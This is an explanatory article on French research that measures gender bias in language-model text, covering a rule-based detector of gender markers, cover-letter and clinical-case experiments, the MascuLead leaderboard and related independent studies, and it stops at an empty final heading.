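# Aurélie Névéol and Fanny Ducel's research on gender bias in French text generation

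## How can a program detect gender bias in French text?

Fanny Ducel, Aurélie Névéol and Karën Fort study stereotypes in the text that language models write. They work in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, and experiment mostly on French. Since 2024 they have measured which gender models give to people of unspecified gender, first job applicants and then patients in invented clinical cases. In 2026 they studied gender-inclusive wording in users' instructions. The models are autoregressive, meaning they write by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) after another, as ChatGPT does.

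Ducel began a doctorate in 2023 at LISN, a laboratory of the CNRS and Université Paris-Saclay, under Névéol and Fort, who works at the LORIA laboratory in Nancy. Ducel's CV of June 2026 lists the thesis defence for autumn 2026, but as of early December it is unclear whether it has taken place. The work is part of InExtenso, a project that Fort coordinates between LORIA, LISN and the university hospital in Rouen. The French National Research Agency funds the project with 581,601 euros over 48 months from September 2023. *Intrinsic and Extrinsic evaluation of biases in large language models* (Fort, 2023) describes a plan to trace bias from the inside of a model through the text it generates to medical uses, such as help with diagnosing mental illness.

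In this work, a stereotypical bias is an undesirable association, based on beliefs about a social group, that can cause harm. In their November 2024 slides, *Comment caractériser, comprendre et évaluer les biais stéréotypés*, Ducel, Névéol and Fort distinguish two kinds of harm. Representational harm comes from depicting a group unfavourably or leaving it out, as when a model writes every engineer as a man. Allocational harm comes from denying a group a resource or an opportunity. As an example, the slides cite a press report about an Austrian job-centre chatbot that would not steer women towards computing.

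### Earlier tests

Ducel, Névéol and Fort (2024), in *La recherche sur les biais dans les modèles de langue est biaisée*, reviewed 103 articles from 2016 to 2023 on stereotypical bias. Of these, 73 present experimental work on language models (a test set or a way to reduce or measure bias). All but two of the 73 cover English, and 79% cover only English. In 21 articles, the researchers never say that the language they study is English. The sample probably inflates these figures because the review covers only articles written in English. Ducel, Névéol and Fort acknowledge that this leaves out research published in other languages.

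Ducel and colleagues saw a second gap in the methods. Some measures compare the vectors a model uses to represent words, others use the probabilities it assigns to sentences, and others examine the text it generates. They did not count how many studies use each, but the two English test sets they describe as very widely used, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, both work with probabilities. In *You'll be a nurse, my son!* (2024), the journal version of their study of cover letters, Ducel, Névéol and Fort write that earlier articles "focus mainly on English and on pre-training tasks". Pre-training tasks are the exercises from which a model first learns, such as guessing a missing word.

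In 2022, Névéol, Fort and two colleagues published a test of this kind, French CrowS-Pairs. They translated the American set of 1,508 sentence pairs, adapted it to French culture, and added French stereotypes collected on an open citizen-science platform. The sentences in a pair differ by a single word, as in "gay men are emotionally fragile" and "straight men are emotionally fragile". The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, so an unbiased model would score 50%.

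People don't ask models for such sentences, though, and the model doesn't write any in this test. In their review, Ducel and colleagues also object that sentence pairs suit masked language models, which fill in hidden words, and that nobody had yet established how well they work for autoregressive ones. They add that the pairs can sound artificial and that different measures sometimes give incompatible results for the same model. According to the slides, developers may also train a model on a public test set, after which its score means little.

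HONEST, one of the existing measures of finished text, counts the offensive completions a model produces for openings such as "women are good at". Researchers write these openings for experiments. For the doctorate, the team wanted a text that people actually request from a chatbot, so they chose the cover letter.

### Gender in French grammar

French is an inflected language, meaning that its word endings carry grammatical information, including gender. A job applicant writing in French has to choose between "motivé" and "motivée", while the English "motivated" doesn't show the writer's gender. A word whose form shows masculine or feminine gender is a gender marker. In a letter written in the first person, the relevant markers are nouns for the writer ("coiffeur" or "coiffeuse", hairdresser), adjectives ("minutieux" or "minutieuse", meticulous) and past participles ("diplômé" or "diplômée",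 holding a degree). Some words, such as "artiste" and "dynamique", are epicene, meaning that they have one form for both genders.

In their review, Ducel and colleagues discuss another advantage gender has over most social categories. White or heterosexual people rarely mention that they are white or heterosexual, so texts by members of dominant groups often contain no sign of their membership. But men writing in French mark themselves as masculine just as women mark themselves as feminine, so a program can count both. Ducel and colleagues also suggest that gender may be easier to publish on.

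A program has to work out which gendered words in a French cover letter describe the writer, because most don't. "Expérience" is feminine and "emploi" (job) is masculine, whoever is applying. A program that only counted gendered endings would be measuring the vocabulary of job applications.

### The detector

Ducel, Névéol and Fort presented the detector in *Évaluation automatique des biais de genre dans des modèles de langue auto-régressifs* at TALN, the French conference on language processing, in July 2024. The detector first parses the letter with spaCy, a free software library for analysing text, and CamemBERT, a masked language model for French. This step identifies each word's part of speech and its gender, if it has one, and links the word to others in the sentence. For example, the program can connect "motivée" with "je" in "je suis motivée".

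It then applies three rules, and a word has to satisfy all that apply to it.

1. The word must have a grammatical link to the first person singular, for instance to the pronoun "je".
2. It must be a noun for a human being, or else an adjective or past participle that describes a human being or the first-person pronoun. The program looks nouns up in a list of 7,230, which contains "boulanger" (baker) but not "table".
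3. If the word is epicene, a gendered determiner must come before it. "Une artiste" counts as feminine, while "artiste" with no article counts as nothing.

Finally, the program counts the markers and labels the letter masculine or feminine, depending on which gender has more. It labels a letter neutral if it has no markers, and ambiguous if it has as many masculine as feminine markers.

The team compiled the noun list from several French lexical databases and a 1999 guide to feminine job titles, then corrected it by hand. Ducel and colleagues present their method as more objective and exhaustive than earlier work based on word lists. That is true for adjectives and participles, which need no list, but the detector still needs one for nouns and will not count a job title missing from it.

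One of their examples shows how the rules work. In the prompt (the text given to the model), the writer says they have a diploma in hairdressing, are looking for a job and are a good match for the offer "car ..." (because). The prompt is neutral, meaning it contains no gender information. It reads like the beginning of a letter because most of the models they tested, including BLOOM-7b, the one used here, are base models, trained only to continue text. Instruction-tuned models are trained further to follow requests.

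In BLOOM-7b's continuation, the writer has worked in several salons "en tant que coiffeuse" (as a hairdresser). "Coiffeuse" counts as a gender marker because it is a feminine noun for a human being and refers to the "je" of the letter. The writer is then described as "très minutieuse et organisée" and "dynamique et motivée". Three of these adjectives are feminine and also count, but "dynamique" does not because it has the same form in the masculine and feminine and has no determiner before it.

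Several other words in the passage could mislead a cruder program. "Coiffure" and "expérience" are feminine nouns for things, and "clients" is a masculine noun that refers to the customers. The participle in "j'ai travaillé" (I have worked) looks masculine but doesn't indicate the writer's gender, because a French participle does not agree with its subject after the verb "avoir". The program counts four feminine markers and no masculine ones, so it labels the letter feminine. This gender came from the model, since the prompt did not specify one.

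These rules fit texts in which the writer is the person being studied. The team also released a version for third-person texts, and later adapted the detector to patients in clinical cases.

### Accuracy

To check the program, one of the three authors labelled 600 generated French letters by hand, and the other two each labelled 60 of them. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If two people agree on 90% of texts and would have agreed on 40% by chance, kappa is (90 − 40) / (100 − 40), or about 83%. The author who labelled all 600 letters reached a kappa of 82.8% with the second author and 87.1% with the third. When two authors disagreed, one of them had usually missed a masculine marker or counted a word that did not refer to the writer.

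The detector's label matched the hand-made label for 92.8% of the letters, though results vary by label. In the table, precision is the share of the detector's labels that were correct, recall is the share of real cases it found, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The second column of counts is calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Label | Letters, by hand | Letters, by detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
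|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | 276 | 265 | 0.962 | 0.923 | 0.942 |
| Feminine | 139 | 135 | 0.955 | 0.928 | 0.941 |
| Neutral | 167 | 181 | 0.895 | 0.970 | 0.931 |
| Ambiguous | 18 | 19 | 0.578 | 0.611 | 0.594 |

The program is weakest on ambiguous letters. Its F1 of 0.594 is poor, and also uncertain because there were only 18 cases. A letter is ambiguous when its masculine and feminine words tie, so one missed or wrongly counted word is enough for the program to label it masculine or feminine instead.

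The detector's other errors lead Ducel and colleagues to conclude that their results understate the share of masculine letters. The detector misses some gender markers, especially masculine ones, and labels a letter neutral when it misses all of them. In the table, masculine letters outnumber feminine ones by 22.8 percentage points when labelled by hand and by 21.7 when labelled by the detector. This suggests an error of roughly one point, which is small compared with the differences the team reported. The researchers also attribute some of the underestimation to generated texts that are not cover letters or that ignore the requested occupation. These texts enlarge the neutral category, and the check on labels does not capture their effect.

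They did the same for Italian, with a much shorter list of 388 pairs of masculine and feminine nouns. The detector was right for 96% of 200 texts. Kappa between the two annotators was lower, at 70.14%, but only 20 texts were labelled by both annotators. They disagreed on three, again because of overlooked masculine markers.

### Gender Gap and Gender Shift

The authors use the labels to calculate two measures. The Gender Gap is the percentage of texts labelled masculine minus the percentage labelled feminine. It runs from −100, if every text is feminine, to 100, if every text is masculine. The authors consider 0 ideal. Suppose a model writes 20 letters from a neutral prompt, and 10 are labelled masculine, 4 feminine, 5 neutral and 1 ambiguous. The Gender Gap is 50 − 20 = 30.

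The Gender Shift applies to gendered prompts, which specify a gender, as in "Je suis diplômée" ("I hold a degree", written by a woman). It is the share of texts that contradict the gender in the prompt. Under the definition on the detector's website, hosted by the Sémagramme research team, ambiguous texts count as contradictions and neutral ones do not. If a feminine prompt produces 12 feminine, 3 masculine, 1 ambiguous and 4 neutral letters, the Gender Shift is 4 out of 20, or 20%.

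Ducel and colleagues give a real example in their slides. Vigogne-2-7b, an instruction-tuned French model, received a prompt from a woman with a diploma in car body repair ("diplômée", in the feminine). The letter it produced describes the writer in the masculine, as "un travailleur acharné" (a hard worker), "prêt" (ready) and "formé" (trained).

The formula in the slides gives the wrong figures if applied as written. It adds the share of contradictions under masculine prompts to the share under feminine prompts, so the result could reach 200%, although the stated maximum is 100. The team's published overall figure for cover letters, 14%, is in practice the average of the 10% for masculine prompts and the 18% for feminine ones.

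Both measures summarize many texts in one number, and the Gender Gap can hide the stereotypes the team is looking for. For example, a model might write 100 letters for masons, 70 masculine and 10 feminine, and 100 for hairdressers, 10 masculine and 70 feminine. The gaps are 60 and −60, but the gap over all 200 letters is 0, the same as if the model had written equal numbers of masculine and feminine letters for each trade. The team therefore also calculates the gap for each occupation. Differences between occupations point to stereotypes about particular jobs, while a general surplus of masculine letters points to a masculine default, which means treating the masculine as standard when no gender has been given.

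Neutral text lowers the gap as well. For example, 72.5% of the Italian letters written by the multilingual model xglm were neutral, and its gap was only 14, even though it wrote more than three times as many masculine letters as feminine ones. In French, mistral-7b-v0.3 is at the top of Sémagramme's *Bias Leaderboard for Neutral Prompts* (2025), which ranks models by Gender Gap, with 0.71. A reader cannot tell from that figure alone whether the model balances the genders within each occupation, has opposite stereotypes that cancel out, or mostly avoids gender markers.

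This is partly deliberate. Ducel and colleagues argue that a fair model would either use few gender markers or produce masculine and feminine ones in equal number, so a model that avoids gender should score well. Avoiding gender becomes a problem when the few gendered texts are mostly masculine or mostly feminine, or when a text is neutral only because the model went off topic. The Gender Shift is lenient in the same way, since a model can ignore "diplômée" and write a letter with no markers without penalty. That measure also depends partly on the ambiguous label, which the detector gets wrong most often.

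The choice of 0 as the ideal is also debatable. One could instead compare a model's letters with the actual proportions of men and women in each occupation, so that writing mostly masculine letters for masons would not be an error. The researchers reject this standard because they argue that employment statistics themselves result from bias and discrimination, and that a model should not guess a person's gender from an occupation. Their measures therefore show how far a model departs from equal treatment, but it would take a separate comparison to show whether it exaggerates the imbalance in the workforce.

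### Two genders

Ducel and colleagues' detector recognises only masculine and feminine because it relies on the forms that French grammar marks. In their review of the literature, they had criticised the same limit in other people's work, finding that 56 of the 60 experimental articles on gender bias treated gender as binary. They said this makes non-binary people invisible.

In their 2024 paper, Ducel and colleagues concede that the gender markers a person uses may not reflect the full complexity of that person's gender identity. They consider it reasonable to assume that most people who write about themselves in the feminine identify with a gender close to the feminine and that readers would see them that way, and likewise for the masculine. The assumption about readers matters more for measuring stereotypes, because a generated letter has no real author and only the reader's impression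 counts. Job titles are weaker evidence of gender than adjectives, since some French women call themselves "ingénieur" or "directeur", using the masculine as a generic form meant to cover people of any gender.

The program's ambiguous label does not reliably identify non-binary writers. The researchers note that a text mixing masculine and feminine forms could represent someone who alternates between them on purpose, but the program cannot distinguish this from a model's failure to keep its character's gender consistent. They suggest studying non-binary identities in later work. They also point out that sexual orientation and social class are even harder to detect, because French has no word endings that mark either.

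## What do models write when asked for a job application?

Ducel and colleagues had six models write French cover letters for 203 occupational fields, from masonry to the philosophy of language. They took the fields from two official classifications and dropped any that were too vague ("industry") or too specific (operating machines that finish leather).

The team wrote four templates for the neutral prompts. The first, used in the hairdressing example, begins "Je possède un diplôme de ..." (I hold a diploma in ...). The second begins "Je finis actuellement mes études de ..." (I am finishing my studies in ...) and continues in the same way. The other two add a formal opening sentence to these. Each model wrote 24 letters per field, three for each template under each of two settings that control how freely it picks among likely tokens. The team then removed texts with fewer than five different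 tokens or no first-person pronoun, which left 26,694 letters.

Five of the six models are base models: xglm, gpt2-fr and three sizes of BLOOM. The sixth, Vigogne, is a version of Meta's LLaMA instruction-tuned for French. A seventh model, cerbero, wrote only in Italian. The models date from 2021 to 2023 and are small, with between 560 million and about 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training).

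### Letters from neutral prompts

The detector labelled 42.1% of the letters masculine, 20.1% feminine, 35% neutral and 2.8% ambiguous, which gives a Gender Gap of 22.

The models differ a lot. More than 74% of Vigogne's letters were masculine and 4.8% were feminine, a gap of about 69 percentage points. xglm wrote mostly neutral letters and had a gap of 1.08 points. The other four models averaged 39.4% masculine and 24.6% feminine letters. Without Vigogne, the mean gap would fall from about 22 points to about 12. Vigogne, the only instruction-tuned model of the six, therefore accounts for much of the main finding that models write twice as many masculine letters as feminine ones. Ducel and colleagues write in the abstract of the journal version that all the models are strongly biased towards the masculine, but xglm's French letters do not fit that claim.

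Vigogne's letters were also the most usable. One of the researchers checked a sample for texts that were off topic, dealt with the wrong field or did not look like a cover letter. She found such problems in 38% of the texts from BLOOM-560m, 32% from gpt2-fr, 24% from BLOOM-3b, 16% from BLOOM-7b, 6% from xglm and 4% from Vigogne. Such texts can lower a model's gap, but they can't fully explain why some models had small gaps, because xglm's letters were nearly as usable as Vigogne's and had almost no gap.

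The occupational field matters too. These are the fields with the highest and lowest gaps over all six models:

| Most masculine | Gap | Most feminine | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerospace mechanics | 62.2 | Paediatric nursing | −32.1 |
| Construction site management | 60.7 | Modelling | −23.5 |
| Driving construction machinery | 56.6 | Childcare assistance | −22.0 |
| Masonry | 54.6 | Medical secretarial work | −21.1 |
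| Electricity and electronics | 54.5 | Hairdressing | −20.6 |

The models wrote more masculine than feminine letters for 169 of the 203 fields, and more feminine letters for only 32. Even school teaching had a masculine gap of 14.9 points, although most primary-school teachers in France are women. The models seem to default to the masculine and also follow occupational stereotypes. The average gap is 22 points in favour of the masculine, with paediatric nursing 54 points below that average and aerospace mechanics 40 points above it.

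Small differences between fields mean little, since each gap is based on only about 130 letters. For example, the list contains one field of scientific research twice, with and without a space after a comma, and the two entries have gaps of 34.3 and 27.7. But chance could not plausibly produce the 94-point difference between aerospace mechanics and paediatric nursing.

### When the prompt gives a gender

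For the gendered prompts, Ducel and colleagues replaced "Je possède un diplôme" with "Je suis diplômé" or "Je suis diplômée". This experiment produced another 26,693 letters, including some from prompts in inclusive writing.

| Prompt | Masculine letters | Feminine letters | Ambiguous | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | 60.2% | 7.9% | 2.1% | 29.8% |
| Feminine | 13.6% | 50.9% | 4.6% | 30.8% |

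The generated letters contradicted the prompt's gender for 10% of the masculine prompts and 18% of the feminine ones. Among letters with at least one gender marker, the rates were 14% and 26%.

The letters contradicted the applicant's gender most often when the prompt went against a stereotype. This happened in 52% of letters for women applying to drive construction machinery and 47% for women applying to do car body repair. For men, the rate was 42% in beauty care and 39% in paediatric nursing. It was 0% for women applying to be childcare assistants and for men applying to run large companies. Each of these rates is based on only about 33 letters, so they are less precise than the overall rates.

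Ducel and colleagues conclude that some biases are strong enough to make a model break its instructions. That description fits Vigogne better than the five base models, which were trained to continue text rather than follow instructions. When the base models contradict the writer's gender, they are failing to keep it consistent from one sentence to the next. BLOOM-560m had the highest rate of contradictions, at 22%, and xglm had the lowest, at 4%.

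### Italian

The Italian experiment was smaller, with 2,505 letters from neutral prompts covering 55 fields. Half the letters were masculine and 6.1% feminine, a ratio of eight to one. Masculine letters outnumbered feminine ones in every field, with the gap ranging from 13.1 for hairdressing and beauty treatments to 71.4 for vehicle repair.

Only two models wrote these letters, and their results were very different. Cerbero, a Mistral model fine-tuned for Italian, wrote 76.6% masculine and 5.8% feminine letters, a gap of 70.86, compared with 14.02 for xglm. The published percentages imply that cerbero wrote about four fifths of all the masculine letters. It wrote about 13 masculine letters for every feminine one, and xglm wrote about 3, so "eight times as many" is not accurate for either model.

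Ducel and colleagues warn against comparing the two languages directly, since the fields differ and the Italian sample is small. The comparison is safer for xglm, which generated text in both languages. Its gap was 13 points higher in Italian, so a result for one language can't be assumed to hold for another.

### Stereotypes and employment statistics

Ducel and colleagues relate these patterns to the sociology of work. They cite a survey, published by Bossé and Guégnard in 2007, in which French teenagers thought of gentleness and understanding as naturally feminine, and of strength and courage as masculine. The teenagers saw care and cleaning as women's work that did not deserve high pay, because the skills supposedly came naturally. For Italy, the researchers cite studies in which men tend to choose scientific and technical fields and women the humanities, social work and care.

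They also suggest that social class plays a part, because the most stereotyped jobs are often insecure and badly paid. Childcare assistance fits this pattern, but managing portfolios on the financial markets does not, and its gap of 49.6 is among the twenty highest.

They did not compare the letters with employment statistics, partly because official figures have two categories, men and women, while the detector has four. The other reason is their view, described above, that figures shaped by discrimination should not be a target.

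This is a good reason not to ask a model to match the workforce. But the abstracts of both versions also state that models "exacerbate" stereotypes, and whether a model exaggerates a stereotype depends on what it is compared with. Suppose women hold 80% of the jobs in a field. A model that reproduced this share would have a gap of −60, or −39 if it left 35% of its letters neutral. The most feminine field in the French results had a gap of only −32.1. So the letters as a whole probably understate women's share of strongly female occupations.

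Individual models may still exaggerate. Only 4.8% of Vigogne's letters across all fields are feminine, so it must underrepresent women in most of them. The 2024 study gives good evidence for a weaker claim, that models reproduce familiar stereotypes about jobs and use the masculine too often overall.

### MascuLead

In *Introducing MascuLead*, Ducel, André and colleagues (2025) applied the cover-letter test to eight newer models and turned it into a leaderboard, a public ranking of models by score. They argue that leaderboards influence which models people use but rarely include ethical criteria. The Open LLM Leaderboard, for example, compared over 4,500 models on six benchmarks, none of which measured bias. They write that including bias would make it more visible and encourage developers to reduce it. They consider the test suitable because it has no fixed set of sentences for a developer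 to train on.

They chose four popular models that existed in both a base and an instruction-tuned version, and generated 74,490 new letters. The ranking also includes the six French models from 2024 and uses a plain average of three numbers, where lower is better: the absolute Gender Gap for neutral prompts, the absolute Gender Gap for gendered prompts, and the Gender Shift. xglm came first with 1.08, 7.05 and 32.79, an average of 13.64.

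| Model | Gap, neutral prompts | Gap, gendered prompts | Gender Shift | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3, base | 0.71 | −7.73 | 45.18 | 17.87 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3, instruction-tuned | 47.67 | −0.35 | 67.53 | 38.52 |
| CroissantLLM, base | −8.15 | 9.07 | 57.71 | 24.98 |
| CroissantLLM, instruction-tuned | 23.89 | 11.44 | 66.32 | 33.88 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, base | 33.05 | 10.05 | 40.54 | 27.88 |
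| Llama-3.2-3B, instruction-tuned | 65.57 | 25.47 | 83.37 | 58.14 |
| gemma-2-2b, base | 23.70 | 10.39 | 56.71 | 30.27 |
| gemma-2-2b, instruction-tuned | 57.18 | 28.88 | 46.59 | 44.22 |

All four instruction-tuned models have a worse average than their base versions and a much larger gap on neutral prompts. Exceptions on the other measures include instruction-tuned Mistral, which has almost no gap on gendered prompts, and instruction-tuned gemma, which contradicts the prompt less often than base gemma does.

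Ducel and colleagues add that the most biased models seem to be the most popular ones and the best on ordinary benchmarks. Their figures support the point about benchmarks. Of the eight models they looked up, the three with the highest Open LLM Leaderboard scores rank 11th, 12th and 14th of 14 on MascuLead, where 14th is the most biased. But the two with the most downloads, BLOOM-560m and base gemma, rank 4th and 6th.

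Poor text quality again complicates the comparison. Base Mistral comes second overall, but a language-detection program labelled 40% of its texts from neutral prompts and 49% of those from gendered prompts as English. One text introduces its writer as a very motivated man of 30, then turns into a review of a Ford pickup truck. English text has no French gender markers, so it pulls the scores towards zero.

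Leaving out the English texts would have little effect on Mistral's gap for neutral prompts. If they all counted as neutral, the gap would rise only from 0.71 to about 1.2. Mistral's Gender Shift could change more. If none of the English texts counted as contradictions, the rate among the remaining texts would be about 88%, the worst of any model. For base Llama, 15% of the texts from neutral prompts were in English, too few to explain why its gap is half that of the instruction-tuned version.

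Another problem is that the Gender Shift values are far higher than in 2024 for the same models. The value for xglm rose from 4% to 32.79%, and for BLOOM-560m from 22% to 65.09%. The other four models had values between 11% and 17% in 2024 and have values between 60% and 72% here. Ducel and colleagues nevertheless write that they obtained "the same results" for the models they had already tested. They do not explain the difference in the paper, and the definition of Gender Shift on MascuLead's website is the same as in 2024.

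Two possible explanations for the difference fit the data poorly. If the new calculation counted neutral letters as contradictions, xglm should have one of the highest values, because it writes so many of them, but it has the lowest. If it included the letters from inclusive prompts and treated every gendered one as a contradiction, the 2024 data would give an overall rate of about 33%, but the same six models now average 60%. The ranking by Gender Shift may be more reliable than the percentages, because the six models are in the same order as before, apart from BLOOM-560m. Until the difference is explained, MascuLead's 83% for instruction-tuned Llama can't be taken as the share of users whose gender it gets wrong. The difference also affects the overall ranking, since the Gender Shift is the largest of the three numbers for 12 of the 14 models.

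Ducel and colleagues criticize leaderboards because a single score comes without examples or error analysis, and often combines very different tasks regardless of which matter most. A model that is mediocre at everything can outrank one that is excellent at what a particular user needs. They suggest checking whether a high Gender Shift correlates with incoherent text, in which case Gender Shift could also measure quality.

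Anyone can submit letters from another model to MascuLead's web page *Evaluate the gender bias of your language models*, which runs the detector on them. In June 2026, however, Sémagramme's ranking for neutral prompts still listed only the 14 models entered in May 2025.

### Independent tests

*Job Unfair* (2025), a study of Italian and English, is the closest independent check on the contradictions. Casula, Vecellio Salto and colleagues gave nine models the beginnings of sentences about workers, such as "la farmacista è considerata" (the female pharmacist is considered), and two annotators read a sample of 4,500 completions in the two languages. In Italian, the models never changed the gender of a masculine worker, but they changed it for 9% of feminine workers and 25% of those described in a gender-neutral form. Nine out of ten changes were to the masculine.

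Instruction-tuned models misgendered 12% of the feminine workers, and base models misgendered 5%. Mistral-7B-v0.3, which is also on MascuLead, misgendered 25% after instruction tuning and 2% before. The gemma models were again an exception, with no errors after instruction tuning and 7% before. People read these completions, so the agreement with MascuLead does not depend on the French detector. But Casula and colleagues also found that instruction tuning reduced the difference between how models described men and women in the same occupation.

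Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues (2025), in *EuroGEST*, tested 24 models in 28 languages, including French. They compared the probabilities each model gives to the masculine and feminine versions of a sentence, then checked whether the masculine version was relatively more probable when the sentence was about, say, leadership than when it was about beauty. Instruction tuning did not consistently reduce stereotypes and sometimes strengthened them. Larger models had stronger stereotypes, so the problem may not disappear as models improve.

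Instruction tuning looks less harmful here than in MascuLead, but the two results are compatible. A model that favoured the masculine equally in every sentence would show no stereotypes on Rowe and colleagues' measure but a large Gender Gap on MascuLead. Instruction tuning could therefore strengthen the masculine default without making stereotypes about particular jobs much worse.

None of these tests covers commercial chatbots. *Cross-Lingual Gender Bias in LLMs through Workplace Scenario Simulations* (2025), an anonymous conference submission, comes closest to filling the gap. It covers 4,050 workplace dialogues by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o4-mini in French, German and Russian. The instructions were in English and referred to the employee as "they". About 60% of the gender markers were masculine, although the occupations included as many heavily female ones as heavily male ones. Claude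 3.5 Sonnet leaned slightly towards the feminine.

The counting method is cruder than Ducel and colleagues' detector. It adds up gendered words across a whole dialogue on the assumption that nearly all of them refer to the employee, so some of the 60% may reflect ordinary vocabulary. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and none of the tests described here includes a model from 2026.

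## Who is the patient when a model writes a clinical case?

A clinical case is a short account of one patient's symptoms, tests and treatment. Medical students learn from these cases, and researchers use large collections to train programs that find symptoms or drugs in hospital records. Real records are confidential and hard to share, so some researchers have language models write cases about invented patients instead. Hiebel, Ferret and colleagues (2023), a group that includes Fort and Névéol, found that programs trained on generated French cases recognised clinical terms about as well as programs trained on real ones. A model may still repeat parts of the real cases it learned from, so generated cases are not automatically private. Estignard, Ghannay and colleagues (2025) examined this risk for French.

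Ducel, Hiebel and colleagues (2025), in *Women do not have heart attacks!*, studied a different problem, the gender of the invented patients.

### The experiment

They fine-tuned seven models, or trained them further, on a small specialised collection of 2,048 French clinical cases. Men made up 51% of the patients and women 48%. The models, which have about 1 to 13 billion parameters, were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, two sizes each of BLOOM and Vigogne, and BioMistral, the only one already adapted to medicine. The team left out commercial models because it could not control the fine-tuning on their owners' systems.

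During fine-tuning, the models learned to write a clinical case from a profile giving the patient's age, gender and about 26 clinical elements, mainly symptoms and procedures. For the test, the team wrote profiles for ten disorders, each in masculine, feminine and neutral versions. One neutral prompt for colon cancer describes a 45-year-old with intense pain around the navel, vomiting and anaemia. The instruction-tuned Llama begins its case with "Un homme âgé de 45 ans" (a 45-year-old man).

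The team collected 100 texts for every combination of model, disorder and prompt version, 21,000 in all. It discarded texts that got stuck in a loop or described several cases.

The researchers labeled the texts with the detector from the cover-letter study, which they adapted to the third person. Clinical cases are easier to label than letters because they contain more gender markers. Even the word for patient has a masculine and a feminine form ("patient" and "patiente"). The detector's labels matched one researcher's for 98% of 350 cases.

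Ducel and colleagues' error figures suggest that the detector's mistakes make the share of men look too large, although they write that the mistakes make it look too small, as in the earlier study. Four of the seven errors were female patients labelled as male, and the detector counted 193 men and 153 women, while the researcher counted 191 men and 158 women. This would make the Gender Gap about two points too large, which matters little given the size of the results.

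### Neutral prompts

When the prompt gave no gender, 64.4% of the cases described a man and 33.5% a woman, a Gender Gap of 30.9.

In the table, the real shares come from French hospital data or, where there were too few patients, from medical literature. The generated shares leave out neutral and ambiguous texts. They are calculated from the published ratios of men to women, except for the osteoporosis figure, which is estimated from the overall total.

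| Disorder | Men among real patients | Men among generated patients |
|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer | 100% | 89% |
| Bladder cancer | 80% | 83% |
| COVID-19 | 62% | 79% |
| Heart attack | 60% | 89% |
| Colon cancer | 50% | 76% |
| Sickle-cell anaemia | 47% | 87% |
| Depression | 33% | 64% |
| Osteoporosis | 30% | about 67% |
| Breast cancer | 1% | 11% |
| Ovarian cancer | 0% | 13% |

The models wrote 8.1 heart attack cases about men for every one about a woman, compared with 1.5 men for every woman among real patients. The gap between the generated and real ratios was even wider for sickle-cell anaemia, an inherited blood disease. Depression and osteoporosis affect mostly women, but most of the patients the models generated with these conditions were men.

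Ducel and colleagues conclude that the models amplify real gender differences. That is true of heart attack and COVID-19, which already affect more men. But the models reversed the real difference for depression and osteoporosis, and for colon cancer they produced a large difference where there is almost none. For every disorder except prostate cancer, the share of men is higher than in reality. This looks more like the masculine default found in the cover letters, an interpretation the researchers also suggest.

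They also point out that the fine-tuning cases were almost evenly divided between men and women, so the models did not simply copy that balance. However, the cases for a given disorder, such as heart disease, could still be mostly about men. The researchers do not break the cases down by disorder, so the fine-tuning data may have contributed to some of the differences.

### Clues in the profiles

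A neutral prompt can still contain clues to the patient's gender. The team took the profiles in this test from real published cases, removing the gender but keeping the age and clinical details. Men tend to have heart attacks younger than women do, for example, so a man would be a reasonable guess for a 45-year-old heart attack patient.

How much this matters depends on the number of profiles, which Ducel and colleagues do not give in the article or its appendix. All 700 neutral-prompt cases for a disorder could come from a few profiles, or even one. Generating more texts from the same profile makes the figure for that profile more precise but adds no information about other patients with the disorder. The researchers also do not say whether they kept the test patients out of the fine-tuning data. Some test patients came from the same three collections as that data, so a model may already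 have seen a patient's gender.

Models do pick up on clues like these. In *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health*, Ngo, Bazoge and colleagues (2026) took 958 patient records from a French university hospital and reduced them to social details such as occupation, marital status and smoking, without gendered wording. They then asked nine models to guess each patient's gender on a scale from 1 (female) to 7 (male), where 4 meant uncertain. Most models associated manual workers with men, and office and service employees with women. Several also associated tobacco and alcohol with men. In Ducel and colleagues' experiment, a profile that mentions smoking could therefore make a model more likely to write about a male patient.

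Such clues probably don't explain the overall result. Seven of the ten disorders are not tied to the breast, ovaries or prostate, and for all seven the models wrote mostly about men, with a higher share of men than among real patients. To explain this, the clues would have to point towards men for all seven disorders. The figures for single disorders, including the 8.1 for heart attack, are less certain.

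### Other models

In *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms*, Krieger, Hameed and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of clues by naming only the condition in their prompts. They had GPT-4 and GPT-4o each write 1,000 short cases for each of 15 cardiovascular conditions. Of GPT-4o's heart attack patients, 93% were men, compared with about 61% of real patients in the United States. The French models' figure was close to this, at 89%, so their result for heart attack is unlikely to come only from the choice of profiles.

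GPT-4 overrepresented men in cases for 14 of the 15 conditions, by an average of 30 percentage points. The newer GPT-4o overrepresented men for 11 conditions, by an average of 19 points, and women for the other four. Krieger and colleagues chose conditions with known or perceived gender differences to make bias easier to detect, so these averages may not apply to medicine as a whole.

Not every model tends towards men. In Ngo and colleagues' study, the two Llama models leaned strongly towards men, but the two Qwen2.5 models mostly gave noncommittal answers. Three models adapted to medicine leaned slightly further than the general models they were built on. Nine university students did the same task on 100 of the records. Five relied on stereotypes, often the same ones as the models, while the other four mostly stayed neutral.

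In *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that three of four commercial models chose female more often than male. They wrote 50 case descriptions in which the patient's sex should make no difference to the initial diagnosis, and told the models to answer "male" or "female". GPT-4o mini chose female in 70% of cases, DeepSeek in 61%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 59% and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 36%. The answers depended heavily on the medical specialty, with psychiatry patients always labelled female and urology patients always male. The researchers contradict themselves on cardiology, reporting 100% male answers in the results but describing it as often labelled female in the discussion.

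When Tsintsiper and colleagues allowed the models to decline to give the patient a gender, GPT-4o mini declined every time and the others declined in 58% to 84% of cases. Declining is much harder for a model that has to write a whole case in French. Only 0.3% of the cases that Ducel and colleagues generated from neutral prompts left the patient's gender unspecified.

### When the prompt gives a gender

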